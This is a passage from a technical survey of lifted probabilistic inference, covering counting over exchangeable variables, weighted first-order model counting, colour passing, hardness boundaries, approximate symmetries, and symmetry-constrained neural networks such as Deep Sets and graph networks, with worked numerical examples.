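With two people these are 61 and 85, so the probability of a series is 42%. With fifty people it falls to about 0.04%, and the only extra work is computing larger powers. We must compute the powers before summing over topics, because everybody is invited to the same workshop.

This shortcut is easy to apply where it doesn't hold. Suppose one factor joins the true-or-false variables *p*, *q₁* and *r*, and another joins *p*, *q₂* and *r*. Each factor is 0.8 if its three variables are all true and 0.2 otherwise. The correct probability of *r* is 78%. If we sum out *p* in one factor and reuse the result for the other, we get 75%, because this lets *p* be true in one factor and false in the other, although it is a single variable.

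De Salvo Braz, Amir and Roth (2005), in *Lifted First-Order Probabilistic Inference*, used an example of this kind to show that Poole's algorithm could give wrong answers. They proved that the shortcut is valid when the variable being summed out contains all the logical variables of its factor, since each copy of the factor then has its own copy of the variable. In the smokers model, Friends(x, y) meets this condition but Smokes(x) does not, because Smokes(Alice) appears in factors with everybody else.

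### Replacing assignments with counts

When everyone interacts with everyone, the problem doesn't split into separate cases. But if only the number of smokers matters, we can sum over that number instead.

Niepert and Van den Broeck's model with a weight on every ordered pair of smokers is small enough to work through by hand. To keep the numbers simple, each pair here doubles the weight of a state instead of multiplying it by exp(1.5). Each smoker also pairs with themselves, so *k* smokers form k² pairs and the state has weight 2^(k²).

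Suppose there are three people, Alice, Bob and Carol. The ground calculation goes through all eight states. The state without smokers has weight 1, the three states with one smoker have weight 2 each, the three with two smokers have weight 16 each, and the state in which all three smoke has weight 512. The weights of all eight states add up to 567. Alice smokes in four states (alone, with Bob, with Carol, and with both), whose weights of 2, 16, 16 and 512 add up to 546. The probability that Alice smokes is therefore 546/567, or about 96.3%.

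The lifted calculation has one row for each possible number of smokers:

| Smokers | Weight of each state | States | States in which Alice smokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 512 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying each weight by the number of states gives 1 + 6 + 48 + 512 = 567. Using the last column instead gives 2 + 32 + 512 = 546, as before. Nobody has to list the states, because binomial coefficients supply both columns. For *n* people,

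P(Alice smokes) = Σₖ C(n − 1, k − 1) · 2^(k²) / Σₖ C(n, k) · 2^(k²)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. The upper sum runs from k = 1 and the lower one from k = 0.

The original smokers model needs both techniques. After we sum out the friendships, a state with *k* smokers has weight

24.1^(k(n−k)) · 46.2^(n²−k(n−k))

and we can add these weights up by count. For a thousand people, one small sum takes care of a million friendship variables, and 1,001 counts take care of the smoking variables. For three people, the probability that all behave alike is 55%, compared with 99.4% if we know that everybody is friends with everybody.

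*Lifted Probabilistic Inference with Counting Formulas* (Milch, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2008) added counting formulas to the modeling language. A counting formula represents how many objects have each possible value. If 50 people may attend a workshop, the formula for attendance has 51 possible values, from 0 to 50. Suppose the room overflows when more than 35 people come. A factor relating attendance to overflow would need 2⁵¹ entries, about two quadrillion, if it listed every combination of guests, but only 102 if it used the counting formula.

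The earlier counting method of de Salvo Braz and colleagues had to sum out counts as soon as it introduced them. The algorithm of Milch and colleagues can keep a count in an intermediate result while it eliminates other variables. They tested this on a workshop with fifty invitees and a growing list of attributes, such as location and date. Ordinary variable elimination and the earlier lifted algorithm both removed the attendance variables first. This created a table over all the attributes, so their running time grew exponentially with the number of attributes. The new algorithm turned attendance into a count, removed the attributes one by one, and summed out the count last, so its running time grew only linearly.

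The order of elimination still matters in a lifted algorithm. The algorithm of Milch and colleagues greedily takes whichever step creates the smallest tables. If no lifted step applies, it writes out part of the model object by object, and in the worst case it ends up with the ground model.

### Splitting a group after an observation

When we learn that Alice smokes, Poole's algorithm splits a factor template for all people into one for Alice and one for everyone else, then continues with the smaller group.

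In the three-person example, Bob and Carol are still interchangeable after we learn this. The total weight is 2 if neither smokes, 2 · 16 = 32 if one does, and 512 if both do. The probability that Bob smokes rises from 96.3% to 528/546, or 96.7%.

A question can also single someone out. We asked about Alice, so the table needed a separate column for the states in which she smokes. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) requires grouped objects to be interchangeable under the current evidence, constraints and query.

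Each split makes the calculation larger. With twenty interchangeable people, there are 21 possible counts, from 0 to 20. If we split them into two groups of ten, we need a separate count for each group, which gives 11 · 11 = 121 combinations. If we know something different about every person, there are twenty groups of one and 2²⁰ combinations, as many as in the ground model.

### When exchangeability guarantees fast inference

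Niepert and Van den Broeck proved general theorems about when counting makes inference efficient. Suppose a group of variables is partially exchangeable with respect to a summary *T*, such as the number of smokers. For each value of *T*, an algorithm needs one state that has that value and agrees with the evidence, the weight of that state, and the number of such states. If it can find all three quickly, it can compute a probability in time polynomial in the number of values that *T* can take.

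This helps only if *T* has few values. Niepert and Van den Broeck therefore consider variables that split into blocks of equal size, where swapping the contents of whole blocks leaves the probability unchanged. A block's width is the number of variables in it. They prove that inference takes time polynomial in the total number of variables if the width stays bounded as the model grows and the probability of a single state is quick to compute.

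One of their examples has 20 binary variables in 5 blocks of width 4. A block can have 2⁴ = 16 different contents, and *T* records how many blocks have each one. There are C(20, 15) = 15,504 ways to distribute five blocks over sixteen contents, so an algorithm has to consider 15,504 count vectors instead of 1,048,576 assignments. With ten blocks there are about 3.3 million count vectors and 1.1 trillion assignments.

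The width has to stay small because it determines the degree of the polynomial. With *k* blocks of width *w*, the number of count vectors grows roughly like *k* to the power 2ʷ − 1. That exponent is 1 for single variables, 3 for blocks of two and 15 for blocks of four.

Counting works without conditional independence, which ordinary algorithms rely on. Two variables are conditionally independent if, once we know certain other variables, learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. No two variables in the three-person example meet this condition. If Carol doesn't smoke, the probability that Alice smokes is 67% when Bob doesn't smoke and 89% when he does. If Carol does smoke, the probabilities are 89% and 97%. A diagram of this model for *n* people joins every pair of them, and ordinary algorithms take time exponential in treewidth, a measure of how connected the diagram is. Counting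 avoids this exponential running time because the connections are all alike.

Conditional independence can also help without exchangeability. In a chain of a thousand variables, each linked to the next by a different factor, there may be no interchangeable variables, but ordinary variable elimination is still fast. Niepert and Van den Broeck's results cover combinations of the two properties. In the smokers model, the smoking variables are exchangeable once we sum over friendships, and the friendships are independent once we know who smokes.

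The same argument works for any set of weighted rules in which each rule mentions at most two logical variables, such as *x* and *y*. Niepert and Van den Broeck prove that inference for such models is domain-lifted, meaning that its running time grows polynomially with the number of objects, though it can still grow exponentially with the number of relations or rules. The result holds with any evidence about individual properties, such as who smokes, but only with a bounded number of observations or questions about relations, such as who is friends with whom. Without that bound, the problem can become intractable.

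### Weighted first-order model counting

Many lifted algorithms can be seen as counting the models of a logical sentence. In logic, a model of a sentence is an assignment of true and false that makes the sentence true. For example, the sentence "everyone who is stressed smokes" has 3ⁿ models for *n* people, because three of the four combinations of stress and smoking satisfy it for each person. A program that works on the ground version checks every person and multiplies by three each time. A first-order model counter solves the problem for one person and raises the result to the power *n*.

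Now turn the friendship rule into a strict one, so that a smoker's friends always smoke. If *k* particular people smoke, the k(n − k) friendships from a smoker to a non-smoker must be false and all the others can be true or false. Van den Broeck derives the number of models from this:

Σₖ C(n, k) · 2^(n²−k(n−k))

For two people the three terms are 16 each, so 48 of the 64 possible states satisfy the rule.

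In weighted first-order model counting, each relation has one weight for being true and another for being false, the same for all objects. The weight of a model is the product of these weights, and the task is to add up the weights of all the models. To express the original soft rule in this form, we add a relation Holds(x, y) and a sentence that makes it true exactly when the rule holds for *x* and *y*. We give Holds a weight of exp(3.14) when true and 1 when false, and set every other weight to 1. The weighted count is then the normalizing constant *Z* of the smokers model. To get the probability that Alice smokes, we add the sentence "Alice smokes", count again, and divide the new count by *Z*.

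According to Van den Broeck, inference reduces to weighted first-order model counting in several kinds of relational model, including weighted rules, factor templates, probabilistic logic programs and relational Bayesian networks. A better counting program therefore helps with all of them. Researchers also use this kind of counting for pure combinatorics, as in *Solving Combinatorial Counting Problems with Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (2026).

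Van den Broeck uses the example of a shuffled deck of cards. The top card is a heart with probability 1/4. If the dealer accidentally shows that the bottom card is black, the probability rises to 13/51. People find this calculation easy, but a standard graphical model of the deck has a variable for each card's position and a factor between every pair of cards to prevent them from sharing a position. Classical algorithms would build a table with 52⁵² rows.

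In logic, three sentences describe the deck: every position has a card, every card has a position, and no position has two cards. Sentences like the first make counting awkward because they assert that something exists. Van den Broeck and colleagues get around this by replacing "position *p* has some card" with "if position *p* has a card, then S(*p*) is true", where *S* is a new relation with weight 1 when true and −1 when false. If *p* has a card, S(*p*) must be true and the weight doesn't change. If *p* has no card, S(*p*) can be true or false, and the two weights cancel. The counting rules then apply and produce a double sum that equals n! and takes polynomial time to evaluate.

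### Finding symmetries by colour passing

The counting methods above start from rules that already treat objects as a group. But a model may also come as a plain list of variables and factors, and then we first have to discover which of them are alike. Colour passing does this. As *Colour Passing Revisited* (2023) describes it, the procedure has four steps:

1. Give two variables the same colour if they have the same possible values and the same evidence. Give two factors the same colour if they have the same table of numbers.
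2. Let each factor collect the colours of its variables in order. Factors that collected different lists, or had different colours before, get different new colours.
3. Let each variable collect the colours of its factors, along with its own position in each. Recolour the variables in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no group splits any further, then merge the nodes that still share a colour.

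*Lifting Factor Graphs with Some Unknown Factors* (2024) works through an example with three true-or-false variables, *A*, *B* and *C*. One factor joins *A* and *B*, and an identical factor joins *C* and *B*, with *B* in second position both times. Initially, the variables share one colour and the factors share another. In the first round, *A* and *C* each receive the factor colour once, with position 1, and *B* receives it twice, with position 2. *B* therefore gets a new colour, while *A* and *C* still share one. The next round changes nothing, so the merged graph has one node for *A* and *C*, one for *B* and one for the two factors.

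The positions matter when a factor treats its arguments differently, as in "if x smokes, y smokes". When swapping two arguments never changes the factor's value, sending the positions would separate variables that are alike. *Efficient Detection of Commutative Factors in Factor Graphs* (2024) is about recognising such factors quickly.

The procedure always stops because the groups can only get smaller. Once two variables have received different colours, they can never share one again (*Coarse-to-Fine Lifted MAP Inference in Computer Vision*, 2017).

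In the ground smokers model with a thousand people and evidence that Alice smokes, colour passing sorts the 1,001,000 variables into seven groups. One group contains Alice's smoking variable, and another contains everyone else's. The other five contain friendships: Alice with herself, Alice towards others, others towards Alice, each other person with themselves, and pairs of different people that don't include Alice. The million factors fall into five groups in the same way. A model with ten thousand people would have the same number of variable and factor groups.

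Comparing tables exactly can miss symmetries. In *Lifted Model Construction without Normalisation*, Luttermann, Möller and Gehrke (2024) give the example of factors learned by counting how often people fall ill when they travel. Alice travels twice as often as Bob, and both fall ill on every second trip. Her counts are twice his, but multiplying a whole factor by a constant doesn't change any probability, because *Z* is multiplied by the same constant. Luttermann and colleagues therefore treat each table as a vector and compare directions, so that (8, 2) and (4, 1) count as the same factor. *Lifted Model Construction under Approximate Commutativity* (2026) goes further by tolerating small violations of symmetry within a factor, and it bounds the resulting error.

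Colour passing closely resembles the Weisfeiler–Leman algorithm, a 1968 test of whether two graphs have the same structure. The algorithm is also important in the theory of graph neural networks.

### Lifted belief propagation

Belief propagation computes probabilities by passing messages along the edges of a factor graph. A variable's message to a factor is the product of the messages it has received from its other factors. A factor's message to a variable multiplies the factor's table by the messages from its other variables and sums over those variables. After enough rounds, the product of all the messages arriving at a variable gives an estimate of its probabilities. The estimate is exact if the graph has no loops and usually approximate if it does.

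Variables with the same final colour receive the same messages in every round, so lifted belief propagation computes each message once per group and tracks how many copies it stands for. In the thousand-person example, Bob's smoking variable receives 998 identical messages from the factors for Bob's friendships towards people other than Alice and himself. The lifted version computes one of these and raises it to the power 998. The results match those of ordinary belief propagation on the full graph.

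They also have the same errors, because two variables can receive identical messages without having identical probabilities. Suppose twelve people have dinner, six at one round table and three at each of two smaller round tables. No two neighbours both smoke, and every allowed arrangement is equally likely. Everybody has two neighbours, so colour passing puts all twelve people in one group, and belief propagation estimates a 27.6% chance of smoking for each person.

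The probability that a given person smokes depends on the size of the table. At a table for three, either nobody smokes or exactly one person does. That makes four arrangements, and each person smokes in one of them (25%). At the table for six, there are 18 arrangements, and each person smokes in five of them (27.8%).

For exact answers we need a stricter test. *Automorphism Groups of Graphical Models and Lifted Variational Inference* (Bui, Huynh and Riedel, 2013) defines the symmetries of a model as the reorderings of its variables and factors that leave it unchanged. Two variables are in the same orbit if a symmetry can move one to the other's place, and variables in the same orbit have exactly the same probabilities. No symmetry moves a diner from a table for three to the table for six, so these diners are in different orbits. The groups found by colour passing can differ from the orbits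 much more than in this example. Each of the twelve nodes in Frucht's graph has three neighbours, so colour passing merges them all, but the graph has no symmetries and every node is therefore in its own orbit.

Finding all the symmetries of a graph is as difficult as deciding whether two graphs are the same up to relabelling, but programs such as *nauty* do it efficiently in practice. If the model is given as a set of rules, this search may be unnecessary. In the smokers model, for example, any renaming of people about whom we have the same information is a symmetry, so Bui and colleagues can find groups of interchangeable variables without writing out the ground model.

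## Where lifting fails and how near-symmetry is handled

Some rules seem to have no fast inference algorithm even though they treat every object alike. Observations can also destroy the symmetry that the rules had, and models learned from data rarely have exact symmetries.

### The boundary of domain-lifted inference

A class of sentences is domain-liftable if every sentence in it has a domain-lifted counting algorithm, one that takes polynomial time in the number of objects when the sentence is fixed. If the sentence can grow too, counting is hard even with two logical variables. Beame, Gribkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Symmetric Weighted First-Order Model Counting*, show that long sentences can encode any Boolean formula, and counting the solutions of such formulas is a standard hard problem.

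Every fixed sentence with at most two logical variables is liftable. An example is "everybody has at least one friend", where people can be their own friends. Each of the *n* people can have any set of friends except the empty one, and these choices are independent, so there are (2ⁿ − 1)ⁿ models. With three people, that is 343 of the 512 possible friendship relations.

*Tractable Weighted First-Order Model Counting with Bounded Treewidth Binary Evidence* (Kůla, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) explains why lifting works in cases like the smokers model: once we fix each person's properties, the friendships of different pairs are independent. A third variable can remove this independence. Under the rule "a friend of a friend is a friend", Friends(Alice, Bob) interacts with Friends(Bob, Carol), Friends(Bob, Dan) and so on, so we can't deal with one pair at a time. In 2014, Beame and colleagues listed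 this rule among several that researchers believed, but had not proved, to be hard.

They did prove hardness for a longer three-variable sentence, which describes a run of a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer. Each object stands for both a moment in time and a position on the machine's tape. One relation orders the objects, and others record the symbols on the tape, the position of the reading head and the state of the machine at each moment. The sentence allows only legal steps. Each model consists of one accepting run and one of the n! ways to order the n objects. Dividing the number of models by n! gives the number of accepting runs, so a fast way to count the models would also count the runs quickly. The sentence treats all the objects alike, yet counting its models is hard, so interchangeable objects alone do not make inference easy.

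The proof shows that this sentence is as hard as any problem in #P₁, a class of counting problems whose only input is a number n, written as a row of n 1s. Researchers believe, but have not proved, that some of these problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

The number of variables in a sentence is only a rough guide to its difficulty, since many sentences with three or more variables are still easy. For example, "at no party does a cook talk to a singer", where people can cook at one party and sing at another, has two variables for people and one for the party. Every relation in it mentions the party, so we can solve the problem for one party and raise the result to the power of the number of parties. Beame and colleagues also found a fast algorithm for a four-variable sentence that none of the lifted inference rules known at the time could handle.

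Researchers have also looked for features they can add to two-variable rules without losing liftability. One is conditions on numbers, such as "everybody has exactly two friends", and *A Fast Model Counting Algorithm for Two-Variable Logic with Counting* (2026) also covers conditions such as "an even number of friends". Another is a linear order, which is a ranking without ties. Defining a ranking normally takes three variables, because it requires a rule such as "if x is older than y and y is older than z, then x is older than z". Tóth, Kuang and colleagues prove in *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains* (2026) that model counting still takes polynomial time if one ranking is built into the language.

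For example, suppose that whenever somebody smokes, everybody younger smokes too. For any ranking of *n* people by age, the smokers must be the *k* youngest, for some *k* from 0 to *n*. That makes *n* + 1 possibilities for each of the *n*! rankings, or 24 models for three people.

Tóth and colleagues prove that counting becomes #P₁-hard again when the objects have two rankings, such as age and height. Two rankings can arrange the objects in a grid, and rules about neighbouring cells can then encode a hard tiling problem. Counting remains polynomial if the rules can use the second ranking only to find which object comes next. Logicians already knew that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary sentence with counting quantifiers and two rankings has a finite model. *Weighted First Order Model Counting for Two-variable Logic with Axioms* (2025) explains that this earlier result did not settle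 the counting question, which needed a more careful encoding.

| Language | Example | Always polynomial in the number of objects? |
|---|---|---|
| Two variables | A smoker's friends smoke | Yes |
| Two variables and counting | Everybody has exactly two friends | Yes |
| Two variables and a tree | The friendships form a tree | Yes |
| Two variables and one ranking | Everybody younger than a smoker smokes | Yes |
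| Two variables and two rankings | Rules about both age and height | No, if #P₁ contains hard problems |
| Three variables | The Turing machine sentence | No, if #P₁ contains hard problems |

### Observations that break symmetry

Facts about individual people barely hinder lifting in the smokers model. We may know that a person smokes, know that they don't, or know nothing, so there are at most three groups, however many people there are. A second property, such as cancer, raises the maximum to nine. *Lifted Algorithms for Symmetric Weighted First-Order Model Sampling* (2023) calls each combination an evidence type. The number of types depends on the number of properties, not objects, so counting within the groups stays polynomial.

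Facts about pairs, by contrast, can stop people from being interchangeable. Suppose we learn that Bob is friends with both Alice and Carol, who are not friends with each other. If only Alice smokes, the rule fails once, and this state is about 23 times less probable than the one in which nobody smokes. If only Bob smokes, the rule fails twice, and the state is about 534 times less probable. These two states were equally probable before we knew about the friendships, but now the probability depends on who smokes as well as how many people do. Alice and Carol are still interchangeable, but a large, irregular network of friends may not contain any two people who are.

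Kůla and colleagues use a rule that, in terms of this example, forbids two friends from both smoking. If we know nothing about the friendships, *k* smokers rule out k² of them, and the number of models is

Σₖ C(n, k) · 2^(n²−k²)

If we know all the friendships, we have to count the sets of people that contain no two friends. When Alice, Bob and Carol are all friends and Dan is friends only with Alice, there are seven such sets, including the empty one. This problem is #P-hard for arbitrary networks, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give one for counting the solutions of any Boolean formula. Knowing the friendships makes the calculation harder, whereas evidence usually makes it easier in ordinary graphical models.

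Some facts about pairs don't prevent lifting, however. Suppose two people are friends exactly when both sing in the choir or both play in the chess club. For a thousand people, there are a million facts about friendship, but the two membership lists contain the same information, and membership is a fact about a single person. *On the Complexity and Approximation of Binary Evidence in Lifted Inference* (Van den Broeck and Darwiche, 2013) uses this idea to measure how much symmetry a relation leaves. The measure is the relation's Boolean rank, the smallest number of clubs that reproduces it, where each club can have separate lists for the first and second members of a pair. For any liftable model, inference takes polynomial time if the rank is bounded, but the time can grow exponentially with the rank.

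Most real relations have nearly the highest possible rank. Van den Broeck and Darwiche therefore suggest replacing the evidence with a similar relation of lower rank. In one example with four objects, reducing the rank from three to two changes one fact out of sixteen.

Kůla and colleagues exploit sparse evidence instead. Their algorithm works through the network of known relationships piece by piece, tracking people individually only while it handles their known relationships. Afterwards it records only how many people have each combination of properties. This takes polynomial time if the network has bounded treewidth. They tested it on a smokers model in which the evidence put people in groups of three friends, who could also have friends outside their group. It ran significantly faster than three existing programs and scaled to large populations.

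### Factors that almost match

Colour passing, the procedure that finds interchangeable variables in a factor graph, requires factors that match exactly. Factor tables estimated from data rarely match exactly, even when they describe people who behave alike. An older family of methods, based on bisimulation, can relax this requirement by comparing the neighbourhoods of two variables only up to a chosen distance.

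*Approximate Lifted Model Construction*, a 2025 conference paper by Luttermann, Speller and colleagues, relaxes the comparison of the tables themselves with a tolerance ε. Two numbers match if each is within a fraction ε of the other, and two tables match if all their entries do.

Matching of this kind is not transitive. With a tolerance of 10%, 0.75 matches 0.80 and 0.80 matches 0.84, but 0.75 does not match 0.84. A chain of small differences could therefore put very different factors in the same group. To prevent this, the algorithm adds a factor to a group only if it matches every member. It then runs ordinary colour passing with one starting colour per group and replaces the tables in each final group with their average.

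In one example, two slightly different tables relate a company's revenue to the salaries of two employees. Given high revenue, the first employee has a high salary with probability 61.0% and the second with probability 61.5%. After averaging, the probability is 61.3% for both.

Luttermann and colleagues prove that, in a model with *m* factors, averaging changes the odds of any answer by less than a factor of

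(1 + ε)²ᵐ

With a tolerance of 1% and ten factors, a probability of 50% stays between 45% and 55%. With 100 factors the range widens to between 12% and 88%, and with 1,000 the bound allows practically any answer. There is a slightly tighter bound, but some models reach it, so no better guarantee holds for all models.

The errors in their experiments were far smaller than the worst case, which requires all the deviations to push an answer in the same direction. On generated models, lifted inference ran up to 100 times faster after approximate grouping than after exact grouping, and even the outliers among the answers changed only in the third decimal place. But Luttermann and colleagues made these models by adding small deviations to factors, so the models had the right structure for the method. On a model with 344 variables that they learned from the records of 4,000 hospital patients, the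 average query time fell from 183 to 105 milliseconds, again with very small errors. This is better evidence that learned models contain usable near-symmetries, though the speedup was less than twofold.

The same approach works within a single factor whose arguments are nearly interchangeable, but checking pairs of arguments is not enough. *Lifted Model Construction under Approximate Commutativity* gives a factor with three arguments in which swapping any two changes the value by at most 10%, while rotating all three can change it by 21%. The tolerance also has to be relative, because a tiny absolute change, such as raising an entry from 0.001 to 0.002, can double the weight of every state that uses the entry.

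### Sampling with imperfect symmetries

Averaging can erase important differences. Van den Broeck and Niepert (2014) warn in *Lifted Probabilistic Inference for Asymmetric Graphical Models* that it might make the most probable diseases in a medical model equally probable. They use approximate symmetries without changing the model.

Their method is a form of sampling, which estimates the probability of an event by generating many random states and counting how often the event occurs. With exact symmetry, lifted counting can generate these states directly. In the earlier three-person example, where each ordered pair of smokers doubles the weight of a state, we would choose 0, 1, 2 or 3 smokers in the proportions 1 : 6 : 48 : 512 and then pick the smokers at random. Without exact symmetry, a common choice is the Gibbs sampler, which moves from state to state by redrawing one variable at a time.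 The sampler can take a long time to move between probable states that differ in many variables.

Van den Broeck and Niepert mix these small steps with larger jumps. For each jump, the algorithm picks a random state *y* from the orbit of the current state *x* under the approximate symmetries, and moves there with probability

min(1, P(y)/P(x))

Suppose we treat Alice, Bob and Carol as interchangeable even though only Bob is friends with both of the others. If the current state is "only Alice smokes", the algorithm always accepts a jump to "only Carol smokes" but accepts a jump to "only Bob smokes" just 4% of the time. These rejections correct for the false assumption of symmetry, so in the long run the samples follow the original model's distribution. A badly chosen symmetry only wastes time. The jumps never change the number of smokers, so the method still needs the small steps. In Van den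 Broeck and Niepert's experiments, the method gave better estimates than existing samplers, including on models with no exact symmetries.

### Reasoning without a complete model

The methods described so far start from a complete model, which can be very hard to learn when observations are incomplete. The algorithm in *Lifted Relational Probabilistic Inference via Implicit Learning* (Ge, Juba and colleagues, 2026) combines known rules directly with partial observations, without building such a model. To test a claim, it looks for a proof that no probability distribution could satisfy the rules, the observations and the claim together.

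One of their examples is a drug trial in which a drug can advance only if it shrinks tumours in more than 80% of treated cases. For one drug, about 24% of observations show shrinkage and 20% have a missing result. Even if every missing result were a success, the rate would be about 44%, so the drug can't advance. We can conclude this without modelling the missing results, although the algorithm adds a margin for sampling error.

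The algorithm is lifted because it treats all unnamed individuals as interchangeable. It uses a single variable for the probability that two unnamed people both smoke, whichever two they are, even if the population is infinite. It runs in polynomial time if the number of logical variables per rule and the degree of the polynomials in the proof stay fixed.

The rules can have three or more variables. This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because the algorithm doesn't calculate exact probabilities. It finds only conclusions that have a sufficiently simple proof and may miss others that are true. Ge and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how well the method works on large problems.

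### What follows for learned models

Hardness results apply to neural networks too, but some matter more than others. The only input for the Turing machine sentence is the number of objects, so #P₁-hardness doesn't rule out a network that answers correctly for every population up to a thousand by storing a thousand numbers.

Such a table doesn't help with evidence about pairs, because the number of possible friendship networks grows exponentially with the number of possible friendships. Under standard assumptions, no neural network can quickly compute the exact answer to every question about every set of friendships. A fast network must approximate, make mistakes in some cases, or rely on special features of its inputs, such as small groups of friends.

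The theorems do not predict which of these a network will learn. If most people belong to small groups of friends, one network might count the groups of each type, and another might memorise the common groups separately. Both could be fast and accurate on familiar data.

A lifted algorithm also has to split a group when new evidence sets some members apart. The experiments in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* test whether language models can do something like this. The models first learned a broad arithmetic rule from examples that left out one subgroup. They then learned that this subgroup was an exception, while continuing to see the earlier examples. They often extended the original rule to the unseen subgroup, but after the correction they changed answers that should have stayed the same. This happened both with further training and with examples in the prompt. A single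 internal component that serves the whole group would explain the pattern, but so would separate components that respond to similar inputs. The experiments did not examine the models' internals, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

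## Networks with sharing built in: what the theorems say

Some networks share weights by design, so we know the sharing is there without inspecting them after training. We can prove which weights a symmetry forces to be equal and what the network therefore cannot compute. Under stronger assumptions, there are also theorems about how many training examples the sharing saves.

### From a symmetry to a set of weights

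Take a layer with one input and one output per person. In an ordinary layer, every output has its own weight for every input, so person *i*'s output is

yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

before the activation function, which treats every output alike. For three people there are nine weights. If the people are interchangeable, the layer should be equivariant, so that reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. This holds for all inputs only if the weight from *j* to *i* stays the same when we apply any reordering to both *i* and *j*.

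A reordering can turn the pair (Alice, Bob) into (Bob, Carol) or any other pair of different people, so the six weights between different people must all be equal. It can also turn (Alice, Alice) into (Bob, Bob), so the three weights from a person to themselves must be equal. But no reordering turns (Alice, Alice) into (Alice, Bob), so these two values can differ. That leaves two free parameters:

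yᵢ = a xᵢ + b Σⱼ xⱼ

The weight between different people is *b*, and the weight from a person to themselves is *a* + *b*. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017) prove in *Deep Sets* that a layer of this kind is equivariant to all reorderings if and only if its weights have this form. For a thousand people, the layer needs two numbers instead of a million separate weights, and the same two numbers still work when someone joins. If *x* is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, setting *a* = −1 and *b* = 1 makes each person's output the number of other people who smoke. When each person has several features, *a* and *b* become matrices.

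The same reasoning works for other symmetries. The connections between two layers fall into orbits, and all connections in an orbit share one weight. In *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (2019), Bloem-Reddy and Teh trace this rule to 1989 work by John Shawe-Taylor, which other researchers rediscovered in 2017. If each layer has four positions on a ring and the symmetry is rotation, the 16 connections fall into four orbits, one for each offset around the ring, and the layer is a convolution.

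For a table of film ratings, we can reorder users and films separately. A connection then joins an entry to itself, to another entry in its row, to another in its column, or to one that shares neither, so the layer has four weights, however large the table is. A relation within one population, such as Friends(x, y), needs more weights because the person in a row may also be the person in a column. A connection involves four places for people, two in each entry. There are 15 possible patterns of which places hold the same person, so the layer has 15 weights.

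### Sums as summaries

A network that gives one answer for a whole group has to be invariant. Zaheer and colleagues prove that a function of a set is invariant if and only if we can write it as

f(X) = ρ(Σ φ(x))

where the sum runs over the members of the set. The function φ turns each member into a number or a list of numbers, and ρ computes the answer from the total. In a Deep Sets network, φ and ρ are both neural networks.

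Predicting the next ball from Pólya's urn is a simple case. If φ is (1, 1) for a red ball and (0, 1) for a blue one, the sum over all draws is (k, n), where k is the number of reds and n is the number of draws. Then ρ(k, n) = (k + 1)/(n + 2) gives the correct probability that the next ball is red.

The theorem assumes that the possible members can be listed one after another, as words or whole numbers can. We could then let φ be 0.1 for the first item on the list, 0.01 for the second, 0.001 for the third and so on. A set containing the first and third items has the total 0.101. The digits of the total identify the members, so ρ can compute any function of the set from it. The form is therefore general, but the theorem doesn't limit how complicated ρ has to be.

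Real numbers can't be listed like this, and Zaheer and colleagues proved the result for them only when the sets have a fixed size. *On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations* (2019) reports that some invariant functions of sets of real numbers can't be decomposed this way. For continuous functions of at most *p* numbers, however, *p* totals are enough. For example, to find the larger of two numbers, let φ(x) = (x, x²). For 3 and 5, the totals are 8 and 34. The difference between the numbers is √(2 · 34 − 8²) = 2, so the larger one is (8 + 2)/2 = 5.

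The total Σφ(x) is a sufficient statistic. If φ has a separate slot for every possible value and puts a 1 in the slot for *x*, the total is a table of counts, and the probability of the data under an exchangeable distribution depends only on these counts. A much shorter summary is often enough. For numbers drawn from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, the count, the sum and the sum of squares are sufficient, however many numbers there are. Zaheer and colleagues show that the probability of the data has the form ρ(Σφ(x)) for exponential families with conjugate priors.

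### Exchangeable data and networks with a noise input

Deep Sets networks give a definite answer, but many outputs are random. Bloem-Reddy and Teh extend the result to this case. Suppose the inputs X₁, …, Xₙ are exchangeable, and the probabilities of an output *Y* don't depend on the order of the inputs. They prove that we can then write

Y = f(η, M)

where *M* is the table of counts, or its equivalent for continuous values, and η is a random number between 0 and 1 that is independent of the inputs. The converse also holds. In the urn example, *f* returns "red" if η is below (k + 1)/(n + 2) and "blue" otherwise. A symmetry of a probability distribution thus becomes a design for a network with a noise input.

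Unlike de Finetti's theorem, this one holds for any finite number of inputs, because it doesn't imply that a hidden θ produced them. An earlier version of the work, *Probabilistic Symmetry and Invariant Neural Networks*, connects it to lifted inference, since *M* is the same summary that Niepert and Van den Broeck's algorithms use. But the theorem only proves that some *f* exists. That function may change sharply between neighbouring inputs, and training may not find it.

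For equivariant outputs, one per input, the corresponding form is

Yᵢ = f(ηᵢ, Xᵢ, M)

so each output depends on its own input, its own noise and the counts. This result needs a further assumption, that the outputs are independent of each other once we know all the inputs. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people chairs a meeting, and we know the same things about both. The situation is perfectly symmetric, but the formula can't reproduce it. It gives both people the same chance *p* of becoming chair, independently, so exactly one of them becomes chair with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. Adding a noise input that both people share would not help either. The outcomes would then be a mixture of independent draws, and the two-ball urn has already shown that no such mixture always picks exactly one of two.

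### Graph networks and colour passing

The two-parameter layer suits people who are all related to each other in the same way. If we know who is friends with whom, we can use a graph network instead. In the common message-passing design, every node *v* holds a list of numbers h(v), which starts out as the node's known features. In each round the network computes

new h(v) = U(h(v), Σ m(h(u)))

where the sum runs over the neighbours *u* of *v*. The functions *m* and *U* are small networks with the same weights at every node.

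A message-passing network computes the same numbers for any two nodes that colour refinement gives the same colour, whatever its weights and however long it trains. Colour refinement, the graph version of colour passing, updates a node's colour from its current colour and the colours of its neighbours. Nodes start with the same colour only if they have the same features, so the result holds before the first round. Suppose it holds after some later round. If two nodes still share a colour after the next round, they had the same colour before it and the same number of neighbours of each colour, so they add up the same messages and end with the same numbers again. The result therefore holds after every round.

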